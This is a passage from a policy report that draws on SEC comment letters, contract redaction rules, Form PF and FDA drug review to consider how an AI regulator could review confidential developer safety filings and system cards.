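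The SEC can plan for December reports, sometimes with temporary staff. It can't plan for share offerings and acquisitions, which arrive unpredictably and are reviewed by the same offices. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that when an unusual number of these came in, the quality of comment letters on periodic reports fell. An AI office is more likely to face this kind of unpredictable work, because developers choose their own release dates and incidents aren't scheduled.

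Larger review budgets have similar effects. Blackburne (2014), in *Regulatory Oversight and Reporting Incentives*, compared industries whose review offices had larger or smaller budgets. The dissertation version, *Regulatory Oversight and Financial Reporting Incentives*, found that managers in industries with better-funded offices made less use of accounting estimates that can flatter profits and were less likely to issue accounts that later needed correcting. The gap between buying and selling prices for their companies' shares also narrowed, which usually means that traders are less worried about what they don't know. But Blackburne also found that an industry's political activity and visibility affected its office's budget, so the industries may have differed in other ways too.

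Reviewers seem to concentrate on companies where trouble is more likely. *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process* (Cassell, Dreher and Myers, 2013) found that companies with low profits, complicated operations, small audit firms or weak governance were more likely to receive a letter, and that their letters cost more to resolve. Of the 6,702 company-years with a letter in the sample, 211 (about 3%) led to a restatement. This evidence supports choosing companies by risk, but the SEC seldom records how it chooses. The inspector general found that only one of the nine offices consistently recorded why it had picked a company for an extra review. The official guidance on selection had been a draft since 2017 and covered only one of the six factors in the Act. If staff don't record their reasons, nobody can later check whether their choices found more errors than random selection would have.

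Scrutiny can also change behavior in ways that regulators don't want. Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2019) found in *The Switch Up* that after receiving comment letters, companies made less use of accounting choices to manage their reported profits. On average they turned to "real" earnings management, which means changing actual business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to hit a profit target. The shift was weaker where large institutions owned much of the stock. Research described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) suggests that stronger oversight can make managers more cautious about research and innovation, though the researchers don't conclude that oversight is harmful.

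### What companies do with length and wording

Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, tested whether companies write less clearly when they have bad news. Li measured the length of each annual report and its Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores. Among profitable companies, those with clearer reports had more persistent profits.

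Companies burying bad news would produce this pattern, but it also has an innocent explanation. A loss takes more explaining than a profit, and a company in trouble may have lawsuits, closures and write-downs to describe.

The Fog Index is also a poor guide for financial documents. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald (2014) pointed out that it counts words such as "company" and "management" as difficult, although investors understand them easily. They proposed a cruder measure, the size of the computer file. After larger filings, share prices were more volatile, and analysts' profit forecasts were less accurate and varied more, even after allowing for company size, industry and earlier volatility. This doesn't establish that longer filings caused these effects, because complicated businesses are hard to forecast and need long reports, and file size also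 grows with pictures and formatting code.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and new requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter explained most of the increase. Risk factors, internal controls and fair value (an estimate of what assets would sell for) accounted for nearly all of the added length. Reports also became more repetitive, with more standard phrases and fewer specifics.

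The threat of lawsuits also encourages longer filings. Since 1995, US law has protected many forecasts from investors' suits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. A company that leaves out a risk may be sued, while an extra paragraph about a risk that never materializes costs the company almost nothing. This is the filter failure that Wagner described in rulemaking, in which lawyers add material because the burden of reading it falls on others.

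Rules and lawsuits are the main reason reports have grown longer over time. They don't fully explain why Li found that weaker companies' reports were harder to read, because the companies Li compared were filing under broadly the same rules. Some of that difference may be concealment, but the studies can't show how much. The cause matters less for detection than for choosing a remedy. A reviewer who has to search 50,000 words is equally likely to miss something whatever made the report that long, but punishing companies would not shorten reports that regulators themselves have lengthened.

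Readers can miss changes in a long report. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014 with its earlier ones. Most companies reuse last year's text, so a substantial rewrite is a signal, usually a bad one. Companies that changed their wording more went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies. Investors did not react when the reports came out. Betting against the companies that changed their reports and buying shares in those that hadn't would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard measures of risk would predict. Changes to the risk factors gave the strongest results.

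These reports were all public, yet many professional investors with money at stake missed changes they could have found by comparing two documents. AI developers also reuse much of their text from one system card to the next, and Mowshowitz skims the parts that look familiar. Requiring each filing to include a marked list of changes from the previous one would take developers little work and would show reviewers where to start. A developer could still hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

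### The SEC's plans to shorten reports

The SEC itself now argues that companies disclose too much. In 2026 it proposed several changes, none of which was final by late November.

- Companies could report every six months instead of every quarter, using a new Form 10-S. By August 8 the SEC had received more than 170,000 comments on this, 99.5% of them opposed, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach that appears in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.
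- Smaller and newer companies would get more exemptions. One would free newly public companies of any size, for five years, from having an auditor vouch for their internal controls. The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality (2026) objects that this is too broad.
- Disclosure of executive pay would concentrate on the chief executive and the chief financial officer, with fewer tables. SEC chair Paul Atkins called the present rules "bloated", as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports.
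- Companies would no longer have to send shareholders a separate annual report, because the Form 10-K already contains the financial information. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* points out that the separate report is usually easier to find and read.

Only the pay proposal deals directly with excess detail. Reporting twice a year would cut interim reports from three a year to one, without making any single report clearer. The exemptions remove some outside checking from companies that have only just begun to report. Dropping the shareholder report would remove the version ordinary readers can follow and leave them only the long one. Dyer and colleagues' findings do support cutting rules that produce boilerplate. An AI regulator could therefore set a date to reconsider each new reporting requirement, since requirements otherwise accumulate.

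### Why thin review still works

SEC reviewers prompt a minority of corrections to company accounts. In Gunny and Hermis's sample, a comment letter led to a restatement for 303 of 26,620 reports, or about one in 88. Companies announced restatements in 9.2% of the years studied, so the letters account for roughly one in eight restatements. The rest came from other sources, such as the companies' own staff and outside auditors.

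Liability gives companies a reason to be accurate even if no reviewer reads the filing. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual report, and a willfully false certification carries up to 20 years in prison. Shareholders who lose money because of a false statement can sue, but they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and they usually sue only after the share price has fallen.

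Government enforcement has weakened. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Actions against public companies fell by 71%, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). The SEC began only 10 accounting and auditing cases in 2025, about a fifth of the average for the previous eight years, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity*. A company weighing the risk of a false statement will probably notice that its chance of facing a case has dropped, even though SEC leaders say they do not measure success by case counts. Their point is fair for any single year, since a few important cases can deter more than many trivial ones.

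Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a direct financial reason to read closely. Jim Chanos, who ran a short-selling fund, began studying Enron's annual report in late 2000. He later told Congress that its notes on deals with an entity run by an Enron executive made no sense even after repeated reading. His fund bet against the shares that November, about a year before the company went bankrupt. Enron had disclosed the deals, but so obscurely that almost nobody followed them up, and the SEC's reviewers hadn't opened the file.

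Few readers of AI safety filings have a financial motive to look for understated risks, because exposing one may not move any price, and nobody has yet suffered a loss to sue over. A government that adopted the SEC's filing rules without the lawsuits and short sellers would be copying the weaker part of the system.

AI regulators could more easily copy the SEC's practice of publishing its comment letters. The letters let outsiders see which reports staff questioned, what they asked and whether the company gave a real answer. They therefore pass the visibility test, which confidential deposit tends to fail. Investors also use them. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016), in *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales*, found that share prices fell around the publication of letters about revenue, and that company insiders sold more of their shares around the same time. The insiders already knew what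 the SEC had asked, so any delay in publication prolongs their advantage.

Those delays have grown. The average gap between the end of a review and the release of its letters rose from 28 days in April 2025 to 100 days in August, and by March 2026 publication was about five months behind. One cause is that staff remove bank account numbers, addresses and tax IDs by hand. An AI office that published its questions to developers would have to remove material that is much more sensitive, including anything that could help someone build a weapon, and would need staff who could recognize such material.

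## Confidential filings with the securities regulator: redacted contracts and private fund reports

The SEC eventually publishes most of its letters to companies, but it can also see material that never becomes public. Companies file important business contracts with passages blanked out, and staff can ask for the missing text. Managers of hedge funds and other private funds file a confidential report called Form PF. Each arrangement gives the SEC access to detail that no one else can see, so both are a useful test of whether anyone there reads it.

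### Asking permission to redact

A listed company must announce a material contract, one that matters to investors, within four days of signing it, and file the text then or with its next periodic report. Some contracts contain details that a competitor could exploit. *Redacted* (2023), an article from the SMU Cox business school in Texas, gives the example of a supply agreement that set out the price, quantity and ingredients of an aloe vera gel.

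Until April 2019 a company that wanted to leave out such details had to apply to the SEC for "confidential treatment". The SEC's *FAST Act Modernization and Simplification of Regulation S-K* (2019) describes the procedure. The company published the contract with the gaps marked and gave the SEC the full text. In its application, it identified each passage, stated the legal grounds for withholding it, and explained why investors did not need it. SEC staff then considered whether the request was appropriate and whether to question it.

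Companies made 1,239 requests in fiscal year 2018, down from 1,413 in 2014. Over those five years staff granted about 95% and denied one. Companies withdrew the rest, including about 1% of all requests that they withdrew because staff thought the information was probably material. The low refusal rate could mean that the review was a formality, or that companies asked only for what they expected to get because they knew someone would read the request. Staff had companies narrow about 11% of requests before approving them, or roughly 140 a year, so at least some of the reading was careful.

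Applying for confidential treatment was expensive, though estimates differ. One law firm told the SEC that legal fees on seven requests had ranged from about $35,000 to more than $200,000, while *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?* (Saavedra, 2023) gives a normal range of $5,000 to $20,000.

### What the old review missed

Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that when companies redacted contracts, trading in their shares became thinner. The part of the bid-ask spread that protects dealers against better-informed traders also widened, which makes trading more expensive for investors. Companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, which fits a wish to protect trade secrets. Loss-making companies were also more likely to redact, which fits an attempt to hide bad news, although a struggling company may also have more to fear from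 its rivals.

The accounting professors Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Nancy Su tried to separate the two motives in work they describe in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022). They used unusually heavy short selling of a company's shares as a sign of bad news that managers knew and the market didn't. Companies with heavy short selling made more confidential treatment requests in the next quarter, and their later profits and share returns were worse. Requests from companies that short sellers had not targeted tended to precede better results. The link between bad news and redaction was stronger where the company faced less risk of lawsuits and less monitoring by large shareholders.

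Bao, Kim and Su did not read the hidden passages, so their evidence is indirect. But if they are right, SEC staff approved many redactions that concealed bad news, even though the staff had the full text. This is plausible because a reviewer can tell from a contract that a price is commercially sensitive, but needs to understand the rest of the business to judge whether the price matters to investors.

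A larger gap in disclosure came from companies that withheld contract terms without asking the SEC's permission. Saavedra collected 2,204 loan agreements from 1995 to 2012 that limited the borrower's capital spending. In almost 73%, the company withheld potentially material information, but fewer than 1% showed that it had asked for permission. Most of the others referred to a separate, unfiled letter about the lender's fees. In the seven such letters Saavedra found, the fees averaged 1.11% of the loan a year, about 40% of the typical interest margin.

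The practice may have broken the rules, or the lawyers may have split the agreements cleverly enough to comply. Either way, the SEC began a review only when a company asked for one, and most of these borrowers avoided review by not asking.

### Redact first, justify if asked

Since April 2, 2019, companies have decided for themselves what to redact in the contracts they file. The 2019 rule let them redact information only if it was immaterial and publishing it would probably cause competitive harm. The company puts a notice on the contract's first page and brackets where it has cut text, but it does not ask the SEC for permission or send it a full copy.

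SEC staff may select a redacted contract to check. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), the staff write to the company to ask for a paper copy of the full text with the redacted parts highlighted. They can then ask the company to justify the redactions and, if the answer is unconvincing, to file a fuller version. The SEC returns or destroys the papers afterward if the company requests it and has followed the right procedure.

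According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2020), the SEC also later loosened the standard by dropping the competitive-harm test. A company may now redact immaterial information that it customarily and actually treats as private.

This is no longer fully a confidential deposit, because the company keeps the unredacted document and the SEC only has a right to ask for it. Staff can't search the hidden passages for patterns, and they have no copy to go back to if the company later gets into trouble.

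The SEC justified the change partly by noting that it had refused or cut back few requests, so it expected improper redactions to be rare. The Council of Institutional Investors and the consumer group Public Citizen objected that companies would redact more once they no longer had to ask. The SEC replied that companies' legal duties were the same and that staff could still examine any redaction. But companies made the earlier requests expecting someone to read them, so the low number of bad requests is weak evidence of how many improper redactions there will be when companies don't expect a reader.

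Staff now check redactions selectively, and outsiders learn even less about these checks than about ordinary reviews. When staff check redactions during a regular filing review, the SEC publishes letters showing that the check opened and closed, but not its comments or the company's answers, according to an article in the National Law Review. A company that has to restore a passage doesn't have to say why, because the SEC worried that an explanation might make the passage look too important.

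### Whether redaction became less justified

*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) first examines whether redacted information mattered even under the old system. Over the 253 trading days after a company filed a contract, its share price took longer to absorb news if the contract was redacted. Company insiders also traded more after redacted filings. Neither difference would be expected if the missing passages were trivial.

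After 2019, redactions became 23% more frequent, and insider trading rose more after redacted filings than it had before 2019. The delay in share prices did not get worse.

The rise in redactions does not by itself show abuse. Once a company no longer has to pay lawyers for an application, hiding a minor trade secret becomes worthwhile. The companies that began redacting after the change were often profitable and spent heavily on research, which fits this explanation. The stronger link between redactions and insider trading is harder to explain this way.

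Han's doctoral dissertation, *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* (2026), provides more direct evidence on motives. After 2019, redaction was tied less to how much competition a company faced and more to how complicated its disclosures were beyond what its business required. Companies that redacted more also went on to do more real earnings management, and their auditors charged them more.

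Han's results suggest that the same companies often both withhold information and bury it, so a regulator could treat an unusually long filing as a reason to look at its redactions. But these results are correlations, and the rule changed for all companies at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Together the two studies make a reasonable case that redaction became somewhat less justified, but they can't show what share of redactions is improper. To estimate that share, someone would have to read a random sample of the unredacted texts, which the SEC could do but researchers can't.

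Companies also adjust one kind of disclosure in response to another. *Redaction as Cross-Regulatory Disclosure Avoidance*, by Floros, Johnson and Zhao (2025), used an accounting rule that made companies break down their results by line of business. Companies that had to report more lines increased their contract redactions more than those whose number of lines stayed the same. *Disclosure Substitution* found that companies that redact required filings publish more information voluntarily, such as earnings forecasts. This makes up for part of the loss, but the company chooses what to volunteer. A regulator that demands finer detail in one document should therefore check whether filers are cutting detail from another.

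### What fund managers report on Form PF

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, ordered the SEC to collect information on private funds, mainly to help the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, spot dangers to the whole financial system. The SEC adopted Form PF in 2011. SEC-registered investment advisers must file it if they manage at least $150 million in private funds.

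Advisers report figures such as returns, borrowing, investment exposures and how easily a fund could sell its holdings. Large hedge fund advisers report quarterly. The SEC, the council and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, may use the individual reports. The public gets only combined statistics, so this is a form of tiered disclosure.

By May 2014 the SEC had data on 21,542 funds from 2,661 advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor (2014). No small office could read that many reports closely, but software can compare them because every adviser fills in the same fields. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* describes how SEC staff looked for hedge fund advisers whose reported returns, exposures or liquidity did not fit their stated strategy or other benchmarks, which led to examinations and enforcement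 investigations "in certain cases." An article on the legal site JD Supra adds that examiners used the data to find advisers active in areas they had already chosen to focus on, such as valuation and high-frequency trading.

Even AIMA, the hedge fund managers' trade association, says in *The SEC's Form PF Data usage* that the SEC makes good use of the data. It credits automated tools, as well as SEC feedback that led firms to report more consistently. The feedback matters because an outlier is informative only if all filers understood the question the same way.

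It is much harder to judge how much these uses achieve. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to report to Congress every year on its use of the data, which gives outsiders more information than they get about redacted contracts. But the SEC's own staff write that report, and phrases such as "in certain cases" leave the number of investigations unclear. Neither the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, nor the SEC's inspector general appears to have published an audit of how well the SEC uses the form. The public descriptions also cover the SEC's own examinations in much more detail than the council's work on systemic risk, even though Congress created the form for that work.

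### Amendments that advisers have never had to follow

The SEC widened the form in 2023 to include reports of certain events at large hedge funds and private equity funds. In February 2024 the SEC and CFTC adopted further amendments that required more detailed reporting. Those were due to apply from March 12, 2025, but the agencies have postponed them four times. Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date* (2026) lists the successive dates as June 12, 2025, October 1, 2025, October 1, 2026 and July 1, 2027. Until then, advisers can keep using the older version.

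While the 2024 changes were on hold, the agencies proposed to reduce Form PF reporting. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), dated April 20, would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. It would also end quarterly event reporting for private equity advisers and some of the prompt reporting by large hedge fund advisers. In September the agencies were still considering comments.

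Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date* (2026) gives a sensible reason for the latest postponement, which is that advisers would otherwise pay to build reporting systems for questions the agencies may soon delete. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw had objected to the third postponement, saying that the agency was "delaying them indefinitely – and as long as it takes – to undo them", as FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reports. The 2026 proposal bears out much of that prediction, though the agencies have not adopted it.

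The higher threshold would exempt almost half of the advisers who now file, but the form would still cover about 94% of the assets reported, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC and CFTC Propose Scaling Back Form PF Requirements*. This is a good tradeoff for a council worried about the collapse of very large funds. It is worse for SEC staff looking for fraud, because an adviser with $400 million can invent its returns as easily as one with $40 billion. The savings would go mainly to the filers, since software does the SEC's first screening and the change would spare its staff little reading.

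SEC commissioners who favored an earlier delay, including Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, doubted that the government's use of the data justified the burden on filers, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2025). Outsiders cannot settle that question without a count of the examinations, cases and warnings that began with the form. A regulator that also keeps secret how it uses confidential filings will probably find it hard to defend requiring them when filers complain about the burden.

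### What gets a confidential file read

The most reliable trigger for reading a filing is one that the filer doesn't control. An unusual number in a fund's return can set off a review even if the adviser doesn't want one, whereas Saavedra's borrowers escaped review by never applying. The SEC could create a similar trigger for redacted contracts by looking first at those followed by trades by insiders or heavy short selling. For an AI office, the release of a new model or a reported safety incident could trigger a review.

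Staff also need to hold the file before they have a reason to open it. The SEC said the largest cost of the old procedure was preparing the letter and application. It could have abolished those and still required companies to send in the full contract, which already existed. Companies would have saved most of the money, and staff could have sampled contracts at random. But a store of confidential files is a target for theft, which is a more serious problem for files on dangerous AI capabilities than for commercial prices.

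Standard fields make filings quicker to read, but they work best for numbers that mean the same thing for every filer, such as a hedge fund's monthly return. Safety test scores are comparable only if developers run the same test in the same way, so an AI office that wanted to screen filings by software would first have to standardize the tests or at least require developers to describe them in a common format. Drug regulators have already done much of this.

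A law can specify who should read confidential filings, as Dodd-Frank did, but the council's example suggests that this is not enough to show that the filings are read. The law could also require the office that receives them to publish how many files its staff opened, how many questions they asked and how many filers had to correct something. These counts would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders tell whether the office was actively reviewing filings. They would also have been useful evidence in the dispute over Form PF.

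The SEC's system is weakest in its consequences for improper redaction. The usual remedy is for the company to publish the passage it should have disclosed in the first place. Investors can sue over a material omission, but first they have to find out what the company redacted.

Suppose, for illustration, that hiding a contract term is worth $1 million to a company, and that if staff catch it they order publication before the company has gained anything. If staff check one redacted contract in 20, always recognize an improper redaction and impose no fine, hiding the term is worth $950,000 on average. A fine would have to reach $19 million to cancel out that gain. If staff read every redacted contract and caught nine improper redactions in ten, a fine of about $111,000 would be enough. When the SEC stopped reading every request, it would have needed much larger penalties to deter companies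 as effectively as before, but the 2019 rule added none.

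## Drug approval: full data, fixed formats and paid review

If the SEC objects to a redaction, the company usually publishes the missing passage. A drug company that leaves a gap in its filing can lose much more, because it cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency can withhold approval until it gets an answer, without having to prove that the company hid anything, and the company loses sales in the meantime.

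On its own, that power would encourage filings that bury the important information, since an anxious applicant will send everything it has. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that drug applications can run to 100,000 pages. At five minutes a page, one person would need more than four working years to read that much. FDA reviewers now have AI tools to help them search, but the agency coped with such filings long before that, mainly by controlling how companies arrange the material and by demanding the raw data.

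### A fixed order and raw data

In 2000, regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a single outline for applications, the Common Technical Document. It has five modules:

1. regional paperwork, including the proposed label
2. overviews and summaries of the other modules
3. the drug's manufacture and quality
4. laboratory and animal studies
5. reports of the human trials

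A toxicologist knows what the fourth module of any company's application will contain. The second module largely serves as a key-claim index, because it gives the main conclusions with references to the studies behind them.

Trial data must also follow a fixed format. For trials that started after December 17, 2016, companies must use standards from CDISC, a nonprofit. One set of tables records what happened to each patient, such as doses, laboratory results and side effects, and uses the same column names in every application. Another set holds the values the company used to calculate its results, with a guide that defines each value. This lets a reviewer trace a percentage in the summary back to individual patients.

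FDA statisticians use these files to recalculate the main results and see how much those results depend on the company's choices. For example, they might count patients who dropped out as treatment failures, or leave out a hospital whose figures look odd. A single calculation can test a claim supported by thousands of pages of documents. Standard formats keep each check short. Otherwise, a full file would be no better than a medium-length one.

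Recalculation can't expose invented patients, because false data in the right format give the same answer every time. A fixed format also does little good if staff accept incomplete filings, and the FDA doesn't enforce every part of its format equally well. KFF Health News' *FDA Lax on Examining Potential Conflicts of Interest in Drug Trials* describes an inspector general's study of 118 applications for drugs approved in 2007, which found that 42% lacked complete financial information about the researchers.

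### One application from filing to decision

Before testing a drug with a new active ingredient in people, a company sends the FDA its plan and may begin 30 days later unless the agency stops it. Human trials typically last five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never win approval, according to research that Cohen and colleagues cite. Before the large final trials, the company normally meets FDA staff to discuss the design, including the main outcome and how to analyze it, and it can ask for written agreement on the plan. Because this happens before anyone knows the results, the company can't later present whichever outcome turned out best as the main one.

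When the trials end, the company submits its application and pays a fee. FDA staff spend the first 60 days deciding whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse it if it is not. By day 74 they tell the company about any problems they have noticed. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists then review their own parts of the application, send the company questions and ask inspectors to visit some of the trial sites and factories. For a difficult drug, the agency may also ask a committee of outside experts for advice, usually in public.

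The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six months. Priority applications are for drugs that would be a significant improvement. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after the 60-day check, so a standard review takes about a year.

If the reviewers are not satisfied, the agency sends a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and resubmit. If they are satisfied, they still have to settle the dose, the approved uses and the warnings. A hurried review can do harm even when the drug deserves approval, because staff may accept too high a dose or miss a dangerous interaction. The FDA publishes much of its reasoning about the drugs it approves, though outsiders see far less of the data than its reviewers.

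### Fees and deadlines

The deadlines come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay toward the cost of review and the FDA commits to a timetable in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that an application with clinical data costs $4.6 million in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for certain drugs already on the market. The FDA expects base revenue of about $1.5 billion from these fees before inflation and other adjustments, almost 6% more than the year before.

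A regulator partly funded by fees from the companies it regulates has a conflict of interest. The FDA's conflict is fairly mild, because applicants pay whether or not they win approval and can't take their applications to a more lenient agency. The industry's influence comes mostly through the review timetable, which companies negotiate with the FDA before Congress renews the program. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the current program runs through September 2027.

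### Whether deadlines make reviews worse

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. In the original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

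The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. A senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 88 of the study's 314 drugs fell into that group, so the two sides probably defined it differently.

The researchers corrected their figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports severe problems with 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of the other 226. Near-deadline drugs were still three times as likely to have a severe problem, but those rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassifications could change the comparison substantially. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, said that the FDA had missed many too,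 and released the raw data.

Later studies disagreed, largely according to who did them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, covered a longer period and again found more safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline. They suspected that staff were skimping on the last steps of review, when they work out warnings and risk-management plans. FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then reanalyzed the data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered errors, added factors that the first analysis had left out, and concluded that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

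Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new black box warnings. They found no link between these outcomes and the timing of the review. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, also had FDA co-authors and found no significant difference in black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That comparison covers the fee program as a whole and doesn't show whether decisions close to a deadline are worse than others.

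*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a study by researchers outside the FDA, reached a different result from the agency's database study of the same year. It followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010 and found that drugs approved near the review deadline had 1.9 times as many later safety events as the others. It counted the FDA's public safety communications as well as withdrawals and black box warnings, which gave it more events to analyze. Drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events, so hurry can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the safest drugs are approved quickly, while reviews of drugs with problems last until the deadline.

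Cohen and colleagues found a way to separate the effect of rushed review from that of difficult applications. Regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, although no official deadline falls then and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. In the United States, December accounts for about 15% of approvals. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same diseases, and they were no more novel. Drugs that were due for a decision in December, based on when companies submitted them, had no more adverse effects than others. This suggests that rushed review led to the additional adverse effects. However, adverse effect reports are a rough measure of safety, and the American estimate is only marginally significant after adjusting for disease and year.

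Time pressure therefore probably does some harm, though nobody has established how much. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might be worth accepting if reviewers were otherwise too cautious. One of their suggestions is to hold rushed approvals for a second look in January. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

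### The 2025 staff cuts

The US government has since cut FDA staff while keeping the same deadlines. In March 2025 it announced that it would cut roughly 18% of the agency's workforce. According to BioCentury (2025), the acting commissioner and a small group planned the cuts without the directors of the agency's centers. The original target was 3,500 jobs, though the agency later rehired some people (Venable, *HHS Finalizes Staffing Cuts, New CDER Director*). A commentator quoted in RAPS's *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop* estimated that the two centers that review medicines had 6,100 staff available, down from 7,400 a year earlier. Each remaining employee would have to do about 20% more work to make up the difference.

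At first the cuts seemed to be slowing reviews. Claud and Butler (2025), in *Reports Document FDA Review Delays*, relayed press reports of a "traffic jam" at the drug center that April, largely because senior posts were empty. But over the full year the center met its review goals 96% of the time, according to the head of its new drugs office in RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026). An Endpoints News analysis of all 53 novel medicines approved that year reached a similar conclusion, according to the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). That analysis covered only approved drugs, so it may miss delays to applications still waiting for a decision.

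BioSpace's *Calls for Leadership Stability and Rare Disease Follow-Through at FDA in 2026* gives a gloomier account of missed deadlines and less written guidance for companies. The two accounts are compatible, since staff short of time will put the deadlines everyone watches first and let other work slip. The FDA's report on fiscal year 2025 offers some support, as it shows that the agency could still meet at most 26 of 30 procedural goals, which cover supporting work such as arranging meetings with companies.

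These figures don't measure whether reviewers were as careful as before. In Downing and colleagues' sample, drugs that developed safety problems typically did so 4.2 years after approval. If reviewers missed more in 2025, much of the evidence will not appear until 2029 or later. An AI office that published only the percentage of filings it reviewed on time would likewise leave the public unable to judge the quality of its reviews.

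The cuts could also threaten the fees, because the law lets the FDA collect them only while the government keeps up its own funding. Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews* reported that layoffs might breach those conditions. The conditions were a sensible safeguard against Congress replacing public money with industry money, but a deep enough budget cut could now cost the agency its fees as well as its public funding.

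### Supplier files that stay closed until needed

Drug companies often buy an active ingredient from a supplier that wants to keep its manufacturing process secret from them. The supplier can send the details straight to the FDA in a confidential drug master file. The agency neither approves nor rejects the file. Reviewers assess it only after the supplier writes a letter allowing the FDA to consult it for a particular drug company's application. If they find a problem, they explain it to the supplier and tell the drug company only that the file has deficiencies.

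Suppose suppliers deposit 1,000 files and drug applications refer to 300 of them. If each file takes 40 hours to review, reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours and reviewing only the 300 would take 12,000. The saving grows if several drug makers buy from the same supplier, because reviewers can reuse much of their first assessment. Reviewers also know to check whether the ingredient is good enough for a particular drug.

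Active-ingredient files meant for generic drugs are the one exception to the rule that files wait for an application. They first go through a check for completeness, and the FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists drug master files among the items that carry a fee. A quick check on arrival is a reasonable addition, since a half-empty file is no use when someone needs it.

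The trigger is hard to avoid because a company can't get its drug approved without the information. Saavedra's borrowers had no such constraint and kept their fee letters from the SEC by never asking for permission. An AI law could create a similar link by requiring each main claim in a public system card to cite a numbered record in the confidential deposit. Staff could then open only the records behind the claims they doubted.

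Review triggered by release would come too late for some AI risks, however. Leaving a file on a drug ingredient unread does little harm while no drug uses the ingredient, but a powerful model can cause trouble inside the company before anyone outside has access to it. The record would have to be open to review from the time the developer starts using the model internally.

### About one trial site in a hundred

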